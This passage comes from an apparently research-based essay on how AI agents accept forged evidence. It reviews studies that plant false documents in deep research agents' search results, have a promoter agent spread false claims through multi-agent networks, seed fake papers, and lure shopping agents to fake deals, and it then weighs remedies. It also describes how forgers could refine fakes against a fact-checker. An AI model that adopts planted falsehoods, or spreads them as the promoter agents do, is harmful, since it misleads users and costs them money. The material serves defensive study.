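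Two details make the overreaction less certain. Post-trained models gave more extreme probabilities in general, so part of their larger shift reflects a change of scale. The shift also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 in one Gemma model when the prompt stated the share of human texts first. Still, an operator who tells an agent that a fifth of certificates are forged can't assume that the agent will become suspicious by the right amount.

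### Ranking texts the wrong way round

In 23 of 36 conditions without a stated share, the models gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts. Some of these answers depended on trivial details, such as the order of the options in the question. OLMo 2, before post-training, called 89 percent of the chat messages AI-written with one order and none of them with the other.

Several models had negative sensitivity, meaning they ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper segments. On average, post-training lowered d' by 0.34. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the texts well, with a median d' of 1.35 for the chats and 3.70 for the textbook summaries, so the activations contained the information needed to tell the texts apart, but the models' answers did not reflect it.

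Post-training can also improve judgments. In the same study, the model Apertus judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Before post-training, it answered "false" almost every time and tended to rank false statements above true ones, with a d' of −0.88. Afterward, its ranking was essentially perfect.

To test whether training data could cause such changes, the study added 1,994 news texts with correct labels to the training of OLMo 2. This raised d' to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with about zero for both after training with random labels. But on the chat messages d' fell to −0.58, because features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chats. If forgeries differ as much between settings, training an agent on forged certificates could make it worse at spotting forged emails.

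An AI-written text may be honest and accurate, so AI authorship isn't the same as forgery. The models were also small.

### Different faults behind the same score

An operator can't tell from an accuracy figure which of these faults an agent has. On When2Call, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini scored 65 and 64 percent when cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't were weighted equally. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have (criterion +0.76), while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have (criterion −0.64). An instruction to be more cautious might help Phi-3.5-mini but would probably make gemma-2-9b worse.

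Yes-or-no answers can hide an ability that a finer measure reveals. In pilot work for *Represented but misread*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged their own chat messages mixed with messages from students. Neither recognized more than 14 percent of its own messages as AI-written. Yet Claude's confidence ratings ranked a random AI message as more AI-like than a random student message 69 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. Claude could tell many of the messages apart, but its threshold for calling one AI-written was far too high, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the AI messages. Changing the threshold would not have helped Qwen3-8B with the newspaper segments, where its answers would have been more accurate if reversed.

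## Tests of agents that search, buy and work together

Most of the experiments described so far gave a model one prompt and recorded one answer. A working agent may run dozens of searches, take notes and hear from other agents before it decides anything, so it has more chances both to encounter a forgery and to catch it.

### Research agents and a single false document

Deep research agents search the web many times and write a long report with citations. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* gave such agents 100 research tasks and prepared a false conclusion for each. In one task, the conclusion was that a new but nonexistent setting in a chemistry program made certain simulations at least 17.3 percent more accurate, and that 92 percent of research groups in the field had adopted it. The researchers added up to five documents supporting the false conclusion to the agents' search results. They counted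 an agent as deceived only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own in the report.

The agents ran on two open-source programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. One false document raised the average share of deceived reports from zero to 54.7 percent. With two, three, four and five false documents, the averages were 59.5, 61.0, 60.3 and 58.3 percent.

Plotted against the number of documents, the result is a jump followed by a flat line. The zero at the start is weak evidence about trust, because no agent would invent a nonexistent setting along with those exact figures. The flat line is also hard to interpret, because the later documents repeat the same conclusion and figures, and an agent that recognized them as copies would be right to ignore them.

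Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, responded more gradually. It adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports with one document and 54 percent with three, and the rate stayed between 50 and 56 percent with four or five. The researchers couldn't alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources, which may have affected how much it trusted them.

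The researchers also kept the limit at three documents and changed the publisher or the format. The table shows the share of deceived reports.

| Change | Average of six open-source agents | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Obscure publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog article | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
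| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

These adoption rates varied a good deal with the source and format of the documents, so the agents were not responding only to a document's presence. Yet adding more documents had stopped making a difference. An agent can therefore respond in a step to the number of documents and by degrees to their apparent quality.

Gemini's drop from 46 to 8 percent looks like a step, but the levels may be unevenly spaced. In the chemistry task, the prestigious publishers included a fictitious center at MIT, the medium ones a regional research center, and the obscure ones a forum for enthusiasts. Many people would see a bigger difference between the regional center and the forum than between the two centers. The formats also differ in more than appearance, since a social media post has much less room for supporting detail than a paper.

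### Finding a document and believing it

An agent can adopt a false document's conclusion only if it finds the document, so a low adoption rate may reflect poor search instead of careful judgment. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 55 percent of tasks and DeerFlow in 76 percent. But WebThinker found a false document in only 72 percent of tasks, compared with 94 percent for DeerFlow. When they did find one, WebThinker adopted its conclusion 76 percent of the time and DeerFlow 81 percent. Most of the difference in their adoption rates therefore came from WebThinker missing the documents more often.

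With Qwen3.5-397B, both WebThinker and DeerFlow found a false document in nearly every task. WebThinker then adopted the document's conclusion 51 percent of the time and DeerFlow 62 percent, so the difference here came from how they handled the document after finding it.

Timing mattered even more than the source. False documents misled the agent in 40.5 percent of reports when they appeared in the first search, 44.2 percent when they appeared in later searches, and 85.5 percent when the researchers added them to the final search results, just before the agent wrote its report. Greater exposure may explain part of this increase, because the documents added at the end always appeared in the results. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since agents that found a false document under the standard conditions adopted its conclusion only about 67 percent of the time. Continuing to search seems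 to give an agent a chance to find contrary evidence or to drop the false document from its notes.

Before the main experiment, the researchers asked five models with access to a search engine to check every document, and kept only those that all five rejected as misleading. Three of these models later ran the research agents and adopted the false conclusions in 50 to 76 percent of reports. This supports the earlier concern that asking an agent directly about forgery makes it look more careful than it is.

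### Four levels of plausibility

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* comes closest to measuring a graded response to plausibility in agents that work together. It used 540 false claims at four levels of plausibility. A highly plausible claim describes an ordinary event, such as a pop group adding a member. A moderately plausible one is unusual but feasible. An implausible one, such as a claim about a 20,000-year-old electronic computer, is coherent but far from what we would expect. An impossible one, such as a claim about the largest prime number, breaks a rule of logic, mathematics or physics, or an explicit institutional rule.

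Each group had six agents. One promoted the claim, and the other five had no instruction to favor it. For ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a simulated web, where the promoter published a new article every round. Any other agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it. The table shows the share of the other five agents that accepted the claim at the end.

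| Plausibility of the claim | Average of four Qwen models | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, more search results | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 97.8% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 74.0% |
| Moderate | 96.0% | 95.5% | 94.4% | 73.5% |
| Implausible | 83.9% | 74.3% | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Impossible | 82.4% | 71.3% | 75.0% | 57.9% |

In every column, acceptance hardly changes between the first two levels and then falls by 12 to 28 points. Between the last two levels it falls slightly in two columns and rises in the other two. This looks like a shallow step, because most agents still accepted impossible claims. Without any outside information, the four Qwen models accepted 2.4 percent of the highly plausible claims and none of the impossible ones.

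The agents also set the wrong threshold for rejecting claims. Good evidence can make an implausible claim credible, but a sound agent's acceptance should fall to zero at the last level, where the claims are impossible and no number of articles can make them true.

These levels describe the claim, so they show how an agent's prior beliefs affect what it accepts, but not how it responds to better forged evidence for the same claim. The subject of the claim may also account for some of the drop. The Qwen models accepted 98.1 percent of the claims about commerce and 72.4 percent of those about mathematics, and impossible claims may be more common in mathematics.

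Agents in the same group usually agreed on whether to accept a claim, which the averages don't show. When all the agents could talk to one another, Claude Opus 5 agents accepted the claims 47.2 percent of the time, and all five accepted the claim in 45.6 percent of cases. In the other cases, only about 3 percent of the agents accepted it. Persuasion within the group probably isn't the main reason, because Qwen3-8B agents that could search but couldn't talk or keep notes also usually agreed. They accepted the claims 85.0 percent of the time and were unanimous in accepting 84.8 percent of them. The rates therefore mostly reflect how many claims a model accepted, with little disagreement over any one claim. A sharp threshold in each model that only some claims passed would produce this pattern, but copies of one model reading the same articles would tend to agree anyway.

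### Better forgers and lasting beliefs

The strongest models accepted fewer claims when the forger was a weaker model. In the main experiment, the forger, called the promoter, ran on the same model as the other agents. When the small model Qwen3-8B was the promoter instead, acceptance fell from 47.2 to 10.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, from 34.0 to 17.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 52.3 to 30.6 percent for GPT-5.5. Acceptance rose from 64.7 to 81.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because Qwen3-8B argued better than Llama did. The second test used only 100 of the claims, and comparing two promoters can't show whether acceptance would rise gradually as the promoter improved.

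Articles were much more convincing than conversation. Qwen3-8B agents that could only search accepted 85.0 percent of the claims, while those that could only talk accepted 27.5 percent. The articles were about ten times as long as the messages, so the extra detail may have been what convinced the agents.

False beliefs persisted after the researchers removed the promoter at round five but left the articles and the agents' notes in place. At round ten, acceptance was still within one percentage point of its earlier level for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, however plausible the claim was. Acceptance fell substantially only when the researchers introduced corrections to the specific claim.

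One run with GPT-5.5 shows how copies can sustain a false belief. The claim was that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan, which doesn't exist. In the first round, one agent found a single article about the product and answered "uncertain" because it had no independent evidence. In the second round, it found three articles and received a message from another agent that believed the claim. It then accepted the claim and published its own article. The agent was right to ask for independent evidence, but it didn't recognize that the three articles weren't independent. The promoter had written one, and agents that had accepted the claim had written the other two.

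The beliefs also affected later choices. After the discussion, the researchers asked agents to recommend three items of the kind the claim was about, such as wristbands. Between 13 and 76 percent of the answers included the nonexistent item, depending on the model and whether it searched again.

### Fake papers at three levels of quality

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the forgeries. They added fake papers to a collection of 9,878 real ones and recorded how often agents opened a fake while following references. The best fakes appeared to come from leading journals or conferences. The medium ones named minor venues and had small inconsistencies, and the crude ones named invented venues and had obvious anomalies.

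| Agent's model | Best fakes | Medium fakes | Crude fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 91.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 93.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8% | 71.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3% | 26.2% | 7.4% |

All four models treated the best and medium fakes almost alike and opened the crude ones far less often. This pattern appears in each model's own results, so it can't come from averaging different models. It fits Levine's truth-default theory. But the fakes came in only three levels of quality, so the change between medium and crude could be sudden or gradual. The crude fakes also had several defects at once, so the drop can't be traced to any one of them.

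A careful reader might open a suspicious paper to examine it, so opening a paper doesn't show that an agent believed it. Here the fake papers mainly wasted the agents' effort. They cited one another in circles, and agents that opened one spent an average of 55 percent of their steps on fakes.

A fifth model, Llama-3-70B, opened a fake in only 5.6 percent of runs in a related test. But it used its tools properly in 8 of 450 runs, and it opened a fake in 7 of those 8. As with WebThinker, the rate was low because the model was rarely exposed to fakes.

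In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues asked agents to judge whether claims were true, using ten search results. The agents gave wrong verdicts 7.9 percent of the time when no results were false. The average rate rose to 40.2 percent with one false result, 55.8 percent with three and 57.9 percent with five, not counting cases where an agent declined to answer. The first false result again had the largest effect, but the models differed.

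| Agent's model | No false results | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |

Qwen's error rate jumped with the first false result and then barely changed, while DeepSeek's rose by 15 to 20 points at each level. Agents in the same experiment can therefore differ in whether they respond in a single step or by degrees.

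False results written like neutral news reports misled these agents 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent for formal prose with citations and 36.9 percent for informal, hedged prose. The research agents, however, had found papers more convincing than news. A tester therefore can't assume that more formal writing makes a stronger forgery on every task.

Most of these models date from 2024. Five newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave wrong verdicts 42.5 percent of the time on average when half the search results were false, compared with 58.4 percent for the older group. They opened fake papers in 72.7 percent of runs. Zhan and colleagues tested the newer models at only one level of each experiment, so the results don't show whether their curves have changed shape.

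### Shopping tests and live assistants

Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. Overall, the models bought an obviously fake deal 37 percent of the time, but Claude Opus never did. If every model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought the fake about 42 percent of the time.

A purchase rate for one obvious kind of fake gives only one point on each model's acceptance curve. Claude Opus might also reject much better fakes, or it might start buying once the most obvious flaw is gone. The network experiment gives some reason for caution, since Claude Opus 5 agents accepted about 40 percent of the false claims that another Claude Opus 5 agent promoted. To find out how Claude Opus responds to better fakes, a tester would have to repeat the shopping trips with fakes ranging from crude to nearly perfect.

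Assistants that the public already uses make similar mistakes. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real stores, appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57 percent recommended it, 34 percent mentioned it without comment, and 9 percent warned against it.

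The 57 percent probably overstates how often the chatbots trusted a risky site after finding one, because it leaves out cases where a chatbot found a fake store and didn't mention it. The differences between chatbots could come as much from their search results as from their judgment.

A site claiming to be a retailer's official store is more convincing when there is no real one to compare it with. ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* gives the example of Russell & Bromley, a British retailer that went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has its own website. Mistaking a fake store for a real one can cost shoppers money. Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to shop online* describes how its writer lost $150 this way.

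The nonexistent wristband in the GPT-5.5 run also resembles a real case. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* reports that a 2026 investigation found paid services had filled the web with articles promoting a smart wristband that doesn't exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. As in the experiment, one source could produce material that seemed to come from many sources.

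Fake stores may also be getting cheaper to build. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that scammers are using AI to create the sites that assistants then recommend. If so, a professional-looking site should be weaker evidence that a store is genuine, as signalling theory predicts.

Incidents like these show that assistants accept fakes outside the laboratory, but we can't draw an acceptance curve from them because nobody knows how many fakes the assistants rejected or how good those fakes were. Controlled tests haven't filled this gap. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and found none that followed false material all the way through a commercial product.

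### Genuine information rejected

False rejections are harder to document than false acceptances, because shoppers can report a fake store that took their money but not a genuine store they never heard about. In Podqi's test, risky sites were most likely to displace the genuine stores of smaller brands, though this doesn't show that the chatbots had judged those stores to be fake.

Zhan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They worded the same claims cautiously ("results suggest") or confidently ("results prove"). Agents rejected 14.5 percent of true claims with cautious wording and 6.8 percent with confident wording. They accepted 43.1 percent of false claims with cautious wording and 45.7 percent with confident wording. If we treat accepting a true claim as a hit, cautious wording lowered d' from about 1.6 to 1.2 and moved c from −0.69 to −0.44. Cautious wording made the agents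 slightly stricter, but mostly by leading them to reject more true claims.

The experiment was small. Judging from the percentages for true claims, the five models together wrongly rejected only about ten with cautious wording and five with confident wording. Most of the difference came from Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-4o rejected no true claims with either wording. If a larger test confirmed the effect, laboratories that honestly reported their uncertainty would be at a disadvantage, and a forger could avoid the same suspicion by sounding certain.

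## Trials of remedies

An agent can accept fewer forgeries because it has become better at telling them from genuine data, because it has become stricter with everything, or because a check has given it new evidence. Only a trial that includes genuine data can show which of these happened, and several include none.

### Instructions and warnings

Aggarwal tested a simple remedy on the unanswerable market questions, adding a paragraph to the prompt that instructed the models to judge whether a question could be answered before choosing to answer, search or decline. When the models were given the full panel of genuine indicators, the added paragraph reduced how often they committed to an answer from 54.0 percent to 10.2 percent. A placebo paragraph of the same length, instructing them to be thorough and diligent, reduced the rate only to 47.6 percent. The placebo raised the rate for some models,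 perhaps because they interpreted diligence as using the data provided.

The models seem to have had the right judgment already but needed a reminder to use it. With the full panel, they called the question unanswerable in 90 percent of cases, and they then committed in only 0.9 percent of those. Nearly all the remaining commitments must have come from the 10 percent of cases in which they judged the question answerable.

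The instruction did not measurably worsen the models' results on questions that a panel could settle. This suggests that it made the models better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, not just stricter. In a related experiment without the instruction, the models answered 99.4 percent of the answerable questions. The formulas for d' and c imply that this share would have dropped to about 87 percent if the instruction had moved only the criterion.

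But a model can notice that a question is unanswerable without noticing that the data are forged. A model that declines to forecast from a genuine panel should also decline to forecast from an invented one. The nearest equivalent for a certificate would be to ask, before deciding, whether the certificate could prove anything if the supplier might have written it.

Wan and colleagues tried a warning about the evidence itself. A second model, the analyst, read each false claim with its fabricated evidence and explained how the evidence might change people's beliefs. If the evidence implied the claim was true, the analyst added a warning, which appeared in front of the evidence. The table gives the share of false claims that GPT-5 accepted (scored 4 or 5) after the evidence had gone through three rounds of revision.

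| Type of false claim | No warning | Analyst: GPT-4.1 | Analyst: GPT-5 | Analyst: Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt falsehood | 37% | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| Mixed true and false | 64% | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| Subtle distortion | 74% | 36% | 53% | 60% |

GPT-4.1's warnings worked best, perhaps because it had also written the fabricated evidence. The warnings lowered belief among all four models that Wan and colleagues tested, by averages of 8.4 to 40.9 percent.

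Honest evidence also implies that a claim is true, so the analyst's instructions would make it warn about a genuine certificate as well as a forged one. Wan and colleagues report that GPT-5 classified about 99 percent of the fabricated pieces as supporting their claims. They present this as a sign that models can recognize deceptive intent, but it shows only that GPT-5 recognized what the pieces supported.

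The trial again included no true claims, but the results look like the effect of a stricter criterion. GPT-4.1's warnings lowered GPT-5's acceptance, measured in standard deviations with the function z, by 0.9 for the overt falsehoods and by 1.0 for each of the other two types. If the warnings also lowered acceptance of true claims by 1.0, an acceptance rate of 90 percent for true claims would fall to 61 percent.

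### Training a model to decline

Aggarwal also trained a small model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, to recognize unanswerable questions. It learned from 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases came with a detailed panel of figures that didn't help. Aggarwal matched these with cases whose panels did settle the question, so a model that declined whenever it saw a panel would have failed.

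On the original 40 market questions, the trained model never committed at any level of evidence, although with so few cases its true commitment rate could be as high as 8.8 percent. Aggarwal repeated the training and tested the resulting models on new questions about cryptocurrency, sports and weather. Across six independent runs, the models declined unanswerable questions at a rate 62 to 100 percentage points higher than answerable ones. They answered at least 99 percent of the answerable questions and got 89 to 99 percent of those right.

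A model could have scored well on these questions by declining to answer anything about the future, so Aggarwal tested for that shortcut with new questions. Some were about the future but answerable, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. Others were about the present but unanswerable, such as the result of a rolled and covered die. The model declined none of the answerable future questions and all of the unanswerable present ones.

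The training did make the model worse at handling genuine data. The right answer was "yes" for eleven of the answerable market questions. The model gave a noncommittal probability of exactly 50 percent on four of them when it saw two prices, and on nine when it saw the full panel. The training examples used only two probabilities, 90 percent for yes and 10 percent for no, which is a poor way to teach a model to express doubt by degrees.

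The training worked only when the response format included a place for reasoning. Some prompts asked for a line or a block of reasoning, and the main trained model always supplied it. Another prompt asked for only a decision and a probability inside tags, and none of that model's 288 responses contained reasoning. In that format, the trained models' accuracy on answerable questions fell to between 46 and 78 percent. On unanswerable questions, the models often asked for a web search that couldn't help. A model trained on a slightly smaller set of 516 cases committed on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions at the highest level of evidence. Its probabilities were on average 18.5 points away from 50 percent, compared with 7.7 for the larger, untrained models in the main study. The questions also differed between formats, but that wouldn't easily explain the errors on answerable ones.

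An earlier training run had failed whenever the prompt offered a search tool. Only 9.0 percent of its training examples combined a tool with a misleading panel. Raising that share to 25.5 percent and making the panels more realistic fixed the problem. Training an agent to doubt forged certificates might likewise require examples from every setting in which the agent works, including its exact output format.

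### Moving the criterion or improving sensitivity

Dong and colleagues tested separate ways of changing a model's criterion and its sensitivity on FLIPACT, their set of questions about whether to use a tool. To move the criterion, they steered a model toward answering yes by adding a vector to its activations. They then trained an unsteered copy to give the same answers, a process called distillation, so that the change remained without steering. To raise sensitivity, they trained the model on the correct answers instead.

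Each cell in the table gives the value before training, after distillation, and after training on correct answers. The slope measures sensitivity, and the threshold is the criterion, which should be close to zero.

| Model | Slope | Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 0.55, 1.09 | +2.3, −2.1, 0.0 | 60%, 64%, 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, 0.73, 1.22 | +1.9, +0.9, +0.2 | 65%, 70%, 83% |
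| Gemma-3-12b | 0.36, 0.35, 1.56 | +2.2, +0.3, −0.4 | 59%, 61%, 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59, 0.42, 1.16 | +3.5, +0.2, +0.1 | 59%, 62%, 79% |

Distillation moved the threshold without a statistically significant change in the slope, partly because Dong and colleagues chose a steering strength that kept the slope near its original value. A random vector of the same size moved the threshold at most a fifth as far, so the vector's direction mattered. In Qwen3-8B, the shift went too far, and a model that had been too reluctant to act became too eager.

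Training on correct answers improved accuracy much more, but the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to six other benchmarks, where the changes varied in direction and were no larger than those from training on shuffled answers. The shift in criterion from distillation did carry over, moving toward action in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers scored.

The effect of such a shift depends on how readily the model already acts. Where the distilled models had been too reluctant to act, their accuracy on the other benchmarks rose by up to 6 points. Where they had been too eager, it usually fell by up to 4 points or barely changed, but Mistral-Small lost about 10 points on one benchmark. In a related test, Dong and colleagues steered five models toward action on five benchmarks, which lowered accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations. When they chose the direction and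 strength of steering from fifty labeled examples of each benchmark, accuracy fell in only one combination. On the benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding a constant to the model's preference for that word worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 cases.

An operator could adjust a buying agent in the same way after auditing some certificates. But if 5 percent are forged, a random sample of fifty would include only two or three forgeries, so the operator would have to add known fakes. Even then, the adjustment would move only the criterion. FLIPACT contains no forgeries, so the trial doesn't show how hard it would be to train an agent to recognize them.

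### Feedback on whether a source was right

In the urn experiment, Arnold and colleagues found that a warning made models ignore more reports, and they then tried feedback. The same participant reported a new chip in each of twelve rounds, and each time the model stated how reliable it thought the participant was. A program scored this number with the formula

score = 1 − (r − t)²

where r is the stated reliability and t is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. If a participant tells the truth 80 percent of the time, stating 0.8 earns an average of 0.84, stating 1.0 earns 0.80, and stating 0.5 earns 0.75. The best strategy is therefore to state the true reliability.

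Scoring the models without telling them which reports were true made most of them worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, at low effort, stated 0.5 in 97 to 100 percent of first rounds and kept to that value for all twelve rounds. That answer is safe because it scores exactly 0.75 whether the report is true or false. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 also ignored most participants under this rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored fewer than it did without scoring, and Claude Opus 5 didn't change.

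When the program also revealed whether each report was true, Luna's average trust rose from 0.51 in the first round to 0.76 in the last. This is close to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates reliability as

(true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

After eleven reports from a participant who tells the truth 80 percent of the time, the rule gives an average of 0.75. Opus reached a similar level from the other direction, starting with too much trust in participants and lowering it as false reports appeared. By the last rounds, trust in Black and white participants differed by less than 0.02 in four of the five model configurations.

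Feedback moved trust to about the right level, but the trial didn't test whether models could tell good sources from bad ones, because every participant was equally reliable. Feedback also wasted some true information, since Luna, Terra and Sonnet ignored 80 to 100 percent of the first reports, although four in five reports were true.

The experiment revealed the truth immediately and at no cost. A factory might learn that a valve was unsafe only when it burst, or might never trace the failure to the valve's certificate. A forger could also exploit such a system by delivering good valves on ten small orders and bad ones on a large one. An operator could partly prevent this by limiting how much a record on small orders counts toward a large order.

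### A reliable check

Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool that could verify the color code in the lookup task. The model called it at the start of all 144 conversations, and the tool returned the correct code every time. The model's final answer was always correct, including in the 96 conversations where the false code was available. It was also correct in the 48 conversations where the record was correct, so checking didn't make the model reject genuine data.

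The same model had often accepted false codes from a tool result when it lacked the checking tool, but Bronder points out that comparing the runs doesn't show how much of this apparently complete improvement came from the tool. The runs took place separately, and the run with the tool also had a prompt that invited verification and different wording about when to abstain. Any of these differences could have reduced the errors. To isolate the tool's effect, an experimenter would have to assign conversations at random to versions that differed only in whether the tool worked.

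The tool was also free and never wrong, so an agent should have checked every record, and the model did. The run doesn't show whether the model would skip a check that cost more than it was worth, or call the laboratory about a large order but not a small one.

### When the tools contradict one another

A check can itself be wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, studied this with language models that investigate cyberattacks. Four detection programs examined records of network connections that were either harmless or part of one of five kinds of attack. A language model read their findings and either gave a verdict or abstained, which would send the case to a human. Zhang made one, two or three of the programs report the same wrong finding.

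Zhang's remedy starts with a vote in which every program counts equally, regardless of its stated confidence. A separate check compares the raw connection data with past examples whose type is known. If the programs disagree too much, or the check contradicts the vote, the system passes the case to a language model or a fixed rule; otherwise it accepts the vote.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, counting abstentions as errors. The language model is Qwen2.5-7B. Ranges cover two versions of the test, one that corrupted the same programs throughout a block of records and one that chose which ones to corrupt separately for each record.

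| Corrupted programs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71 to 72% | 28 to 31% | 0% |
| Language model alone | 100% | 64 to 72% | 29 to 34% | 7 to 8% |
| Language model with verification | 100% | 100% | 91 to 92% | 87 to 88% |
| Fixed rule with verification | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80 to 83% |

Without verification, the language model seemed to base its answer on how many programs agreed. With one corrupted program, most of its errors were abstentions, and it adopted the false finding only 2 percent of the time. With three, it adopted the false finding about half the time. Raising the stated confidence of a single corrupted program made the model abstain more often but did not make it more likely to adopt the false finding.

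The remedy used the language model only where there was conflict. It called the model for 0.7 percent of records when no program was corrupted, 54 percent when one was, and all of them when two or more were. It thus adjusted its skeptical effort to the disagreement, but not to the loss a mistake would cause. If a forger made all four programs agree, the separate check might still contradict them and trigger an investigation.

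Llama-3.1-8B often abstained needlessly when uncorrupted programs disagreed. On 300 such records, it abstained on 63 percent on its own and still abstained on 28 percent (85 records) with verification, while the fixed rule got 99 percent right.

In the main trial, the separate check was right every time, so an investigator who ignored the four programs and followed the check would have scored perfectly. Zhang therefore corrupted 5 to 30 percent of the past examples, which lowered the check's accuracy to between 90 and 59 percent. When every program was honest, the remedy became about as inaccurate as the check, because the check overruled four correct programs. Giving the check one vote among five kept accuracy at 98 percent or more. When three programs were corrupted, verification with the language model scored between 81 and 52 percent, while the five-way vote scored between 27 and 7 percent.

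Which design is better therefore depends on how often records are corrupted. Suppose that some records have three corrupted programs and the rest have none. Based on Zhang's figures, verification beats the five-way vote only if the share of corrupted records exceeds about 13 percent when the check performs at its best, or 46 percent when it performs at its worst.

A language model can also misread the result of a correct check. In an earlier, more elaborate version of the remedy, the models adopted the false finding in 307 of the cases passed to them, even though the check favored the true answer in all of them. In 88 percent of those 307 cases, the model's explanation cited the check as support for the false finding. Stating the check's result in plain words, such as "supports DoS" for a denial-of-service attack, nearly eliminated these errors. Zhang made that change after seeing the failures,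 so it needs a new test.

### Fact-checkers and corrections

Fact-checking adds protection only if the fact-checker consults sources outside the document. When Wan and colleagues produced their fabricated evidence, they had one model assess each piece without outside sources and another use its objections to improve the forgery. After two rounds, only 12.6 percent of the pieces were still rated low in credibility. A forger with access to the agent's fact-checker can do the same.

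The deep research experiment showed that models can reject a misleading document when asked to check it and still adopt its conclusion while working. A fact-checking pipeline would therefore have to send documents to the fact-checker automatically rather than wait for the agent to become suspicious.

Other agents can also correct a false claim after it has spread. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* reports that remedies lowered acceptance of false claims from 84.4 percent to as little as 27.8 percent. Refutations of the specific claim and corrections from the platform worked better than general precautions, but no remedy eliminated the false beliefs.

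A specific refutation gives the agents new evidence, whereas a general precaution can only make them more careful with the evidence they have. But someone must discover the lie before refuting it. All the claims in the experiment were false, so the drop in acceptance doesn't show how a correction would affect a true belief. If agents trust corrections readily, a forger could publish a false one, such as a notice that a competitor's genuine certificate has been withdrawn.

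### Recording where data came from

Checks and corrections are less useful if an agent can't tell whether two documents are based on the same evidence. One remedy is to record the original observations behind each document and add the log-odds from each observation only once, however many documents repeat it.

Suppose a pressure test multiplies the odds that a valve is safe by 20, which adds 3.0 to the natural log of the odds. The laboratory's certificate, a distributor's summary and another agent's note all describe this one test. An agent that started at 50 percent should therefore reach 95 percent, but it would reach 99.99 percent if it counted each document as a separate test. A separate inspection that added 2.0 would then raise the correct figure to 99.3 percent.

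This method would have helped the GPT-5.5 agent that treated three articles about the nonexistent wristband as independent. But it works only if the record of origins is accurate, and a forger could omit the common source or invent separate ones. An agent could also mistake two real tests for one and give a genuine supplier too little credit.

Digital signatures make the record harder to fake. A tool can attach a signed receipt to each result, covering the question, the answer and the time. The tool signs the receipt with a secret key, and the agent verifies the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes the answer afterward, the verification fails. The agent must already know which public key belongs to the tool, since a forger could otherwise sign with a different key.

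A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this data, but not that the data is true. Signed certificates from the manufacturer would have exposed the doctored copies in the aircraft parts fraud, because altering a certificate would have made its signature invalid. But a laboratory that never tested a valve can still sign a certificate for it, and a corrupted detection program like those in Zhang's trial could sign its false findings. A receipt for a guess that an agent had saved in its own notes would show only that the guess came from the database.

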